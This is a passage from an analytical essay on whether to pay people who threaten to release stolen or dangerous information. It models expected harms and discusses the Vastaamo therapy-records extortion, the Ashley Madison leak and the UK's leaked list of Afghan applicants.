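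In Vastaamo's defence, the money was its own, it couldn't confirm that the hacker had deleted his copies, and paying would have encouraged attacks on other clinics. But its patients had shared their secrets to get treatment. They hadn't agreed to risk exposure to protect other clinics' patients, who would get most of the benefit of deterrence because their records were still safe. Asking its own patients what they wanted would have been fairer, though they would surely have disagreed with one another, and the company could hardly have consulted 33,000 people without making the theft public.

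A government has a better claim to decide, because it answers to the people a threatener might target next as well as to those he is threatening now. For this reason, Britain's planned ban on ransom payments would take the decision away from public hospitals. But if the government itself lost the data, it is not a neutral judge either, since it may want to hide its mistake.

Threateners also find a refusal easiest to believe when the people deciding have little to lose. Suppose a thief threatens to publish a pathogen's genetic sequence, and the laboratory would lose 20 from publication while the public would lose 1,000,000. If he demands 30, the laboratory will refuse even without a commitment device, and he can predict this. But in such cases the public also has the most reason to want someone else to decide, and the thief can take his demand to someone who does care about the harm, such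 as a health ministry.

### The calculation for a very large harm

Let *H* be the harm from a release, whoever suffers it. As before, *f* is the chance of release after a payment and *q* the chance after a refusal. Suppose a policy of paying brings *P* threats over some period and a policy of refusing brings *R*. With a ransom of 30, the total losses are *P*(30 + *fH*) under payment and *RqH* under refusal. Refusing is better if

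*R*/*P* < *f*/*q* + 30/(*qH*).

The last term is the money that refusal saves, and it shrinks as *H* grows. The table shows how far refusal has to reduce threats when *f* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5.

| Harm from a release | Refusing is better if threats fall below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% of the number under payment |
| 1,000 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 40.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 40.0% |

At a harm of 100, any reduction at all is enough, because a payment costs as much as it is worth. At a harm of 1,000,000 the ransom hardly matters, and the condition becomes *R* × *q* < *P* × *f*. If paying would bring ten threats, two of them would end in a release, so refusal has to keep the number of threats below four to do better. A threatener can ask for more when more is at stake, but nobody can pay more than they have, so the ransom will usually be small beside a danger to millions of people. (A concession such as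 handing over a weapon could do great harm of its own, and would have to be counted separately.)

The case for refusing is therefore weakest against a threatener who keeps his word. If *f* were 0.02, refusal would have to cut threats to below 4 per cent of the number made under a policy of payment, and if *f* were zero, it would have to prevent every threat.

But *f* has to cover the whole time the information stays dangerous. Suppose a paid threatener intends to keep quiet, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that he loses the file, sells it or changes his mind. Over ten years, *f* is 40 per cent. If the target refuses, there is a 50 per cent chance that he publishes at once, and otherwise he holds the file with the same yearly risk, so *q* is 70 per cent. Refusal now only has to cut threats to below 57 per cent of the number there would be if targets paid. Paying also gives people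 a reason to look for dangerous information, and anyone who finds some may release it by accident without threatening anybody.

### A release that can happen only once

Adding up releases makes sense for therapy records, because each theft exposes different patients. A recipe for a pandemic can become public only once, so the relevant measure is the chance that it never does. With the same figures, a target who pays ten times has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, chance of avoiding any release. A target who refuses four times has a 0.5⁴, or 6 per cent, chance, and one who refuses three times has a 12.5 per cent chance. Refusal is therefore better only if it cuts threats to below about 32 per cent of the number a payer would face, rather than 40 per cent.

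A target who has no reputation yet and has already received a demand is in a worse position. Even if refusing this once would prevent all later threats, it leaves only a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a release. Conceding leaves an 80 per cent chance if no more threats follow, 51 per cent if two do, and 41 per cent if three do. So refusal is better only if conceding would bring at least three more threats. If the release would destroy the target, or most of the people who might have learned from its example, a failed refusal leaves no later threats to deter. This is a serious problem for the argument from reputation, which depends on accepting early losses for later gains.

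The argument from functional decision theory depends on how well the threatener predicts the target, not on later rounds. With *f* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.5, refusing is the better policy only if he is right more than 71 per cent of the time. With *f* at 0.02, he has to be right more than 96 per cent of the time, and it is hard to imagine a human thief predicting a government that well.

### Threateners who want the harm

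In July 2015, hackers calling themselves the Impact Team threatened to publish user data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, unless its owner shut it down. The site stayed open, and in August they published the data. Carrying out the threat also served their purpose, because it damaged the business they wanted to close.

Threateners who would release the information whatever the target did barely change the comparison between paying and refusing. Suppose three out of ten are like this, and no policy deters them. They add three releases to the total under either policy, and refusal still has to cut the other seven threats to below 40 per cent of their number. Both policies can achieve less, however, because only catching these three or making their information useless would help. A government that refused and then suffered three releases might also wrongly blame its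 policy. One reason to refuse these people remains, since they could spend a ransom on doing more harm.

### Several holders, several targets

People who mean well may also hold a dangerous file. Suppose twenty researchers know a method, and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of publishing it because they decide the world would be better off knowing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 46 per cent, even if the other nineteen think this is a terrible idea. This is called the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the result, and that person is quite likely to be mistaken. Paying one researcher to stay silent permanently would lower the risk only to 44 per cent.

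Well-meaning holders can escape the curse by agreeing not to publish unless most of them are in favour, but a thief has no reason to join such an agreement.

Targets have a version of the same problem. Someone who threatens the whole world can send the threat to many governments and needs only one of them to pay. The threatener in the file game needs a 37.5 per cent chance of payment. If each of five governments has a 20 per cent chance of paying, any one of them alone would deter him, but the chance that at least one pays is 67 per cent.

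### The leaked list of Afghan applicants

Unlike in the Vastaamo case, where the danger was exposure, officials in a British case feared that people would die. In February 2022 an official at the headquarters of UK Special Forces accidentally emailed someone outside the government a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain after the Taliban took power. Recipients passed it on. In August 2023 a man in Afghanistan whose application Britain had rejected posted nine of the names on Facebook and indicated that he could release the rest.

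According to the BBC's *MoD offered to speed up resettlement case of Afghan*, the British authorities traced him, asked him to take the names down and offered a faster review of his case. He is now in Britain. Government sources told the BBC that he had essentially blackmailed his way into the country. The Ministry of Defence declined to comment.

This comes close to an infohazard threat in which strangers would bear the harm, although it is unclear whether he made an explicit demand or how much Britain conceded. The Defence Committee's *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay* reports that a later review overturned 884 refusals of former members of Afghan specialist units, so rejections in the scheme were often wrong, and his may have been. If so, he got something he was owed, though he endangered other people to get it. Moving him to Britain also had an advantage over paying him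 cash, because the British police could arrest him there if he released anything more.

It couldn't secure the other copies. The Irish Times' *Reporting restrictions lifted on secret UK Afghan immigration scheme* (2025) reported that someone had sold the database at least once, for a five-figure sum. A list of names is also much less destructive than a pathogen sequence, so the case is weak evidence about how a government would respond to a threat against millions.

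The government's main response was secrecy. On 1 September 2023 a judge granted a superinjunction, an order that forbade anyone to reveal the leak or the order itself. It lasted until July 2025, while Britain secretly relocated thousands of people. *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (2025), the High Court judgment by Chamberlain that ended the order, describes its effects on two groups. About 20,000 people, including families, had offers of relocation, and secrecy gave them time to leave. A larger group had no offer, and nobody could warn them to hide. Chamberlain had concluded in May 2024 that the order was probably harming the larger group and should end. The Court of Appeal disagreed and kept it in place, reasoning that lifting it would make it virtually certain that the Taliban would get the list.

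Both courts relied on official assessments that the Taliban might use the list to kill or injure people. In 2025 a review by Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant, judged the danger much lower. The Taliban had inherited the old government's payroll and biometric records, and people's neighbours usually knew whom they had worked for. Appearing on the list was unlikely, on its own, to make someone a target. The defence secretary still couldn't say for certain that nobody had died because of the leak.

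Rimmer also thought that the government might have "inadvertently added more value to the dataset" through the superinjunction and the special relocation scheme. Paying a ransom would also signal that the stolen information is valuable. If a government paid for a stolen sequence, a thief who couldn't tell whether it worked would learn that the government's experts thought it did, and so would anyone he offered it to next.

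### Checking the claim

The Afghan case shows how badly experts can misjudge *H* even when they have the file. When a threat comes in an anonymous letter, they may not know whether a file exists. Suppose only 1 per cent of such letters are genuine. With *f* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.5, paying a real threatener prevents 0.3*H* of harm on average, so paying without checking whether the threat is genuine prevents 0.003*H*. If *H* is 10,000, that is 30, the same as the ransom. The share of genuine letters would fall once people learned that the government paid, because hoaxes are cheap to send.

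The ministry could compare the nine names on Facebook with its own spreadsheet. Checking a biological method is riskier, because a laboratory test might create the hazard itself. Having a few vetted specialists judge a written description is safer, even if it leaves some doubt.

A public policy on such threats can also give ideas to people who haven't made a threat. Bostrom warns that concentrating discussion on defence against viral attacks may signal to an adversary that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. A government that announced it would never pay to suppress a particular technique would draw attention to it. The government could instead tell threateners what they need to know without naming a technique, by announcing that it doesn't pay for silence about dangerous information of any kind.

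### Buying time and reducing the danger

Delaying a release is useful when the harm it would do falls over time. By May 2025 Britain had relocated 16,156 people affected by the leak, which left fewer people for the Taliban to find with the list. But those who can't be moved need a warning, so the delay should be short. Bancroft's *Secret gagging order should not have been used to cover up* reports that Ben Wallace, the defence secretary when the leak came to light, told MPs he had wanted a time-limited injunction, to last only until the ministry knew how many people were in danger. The Independent reported that government lawyers had thought an extension very unlikely. The Defence Committee concluded in 2026 that a short period of secrecy may have been justified, but that the secrecy had lasted far longer than anyone first intended.

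Time also helps investigators. The archive that the Vastaamo hacker uploaded contained a copy of his home folder, with clues that investigators said pointed to Kivimäki. He denied the crime, but the appeal court sentenced him to six years and 11 months, and in July 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear his case, as Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reported. He had been free since September 2025, and the police are now looking for him. All this came too late to protect the patients. The British authorities found the man in their case before he had posted the rest of the names, but he was in Afghanistan, where they couldn't arrest him, which probably explains why they made him an offer.

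The most dependable response is to make the information less dangerous. A vaccine, a stock of respirators or better screening of DNA orders lowers *H* whether the target pays or refuses, even if the threatener wants to cause the harm or several people have the file. These measures don't require anyone to believe a promise, and they make threats less profitable because people will pay less to prevent a smaller harm.

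Some information can't be made safe after it is stolen, so it has to be protected beforehand. Finland sped up a law that lets people change their personal identity codes after a serious breach, but nobody can change what a patient told a therapist. Vastaamo had not encrypted its patient database. If it had, and had kept the key somewhere else, the hacker would have had no readable records to publish.
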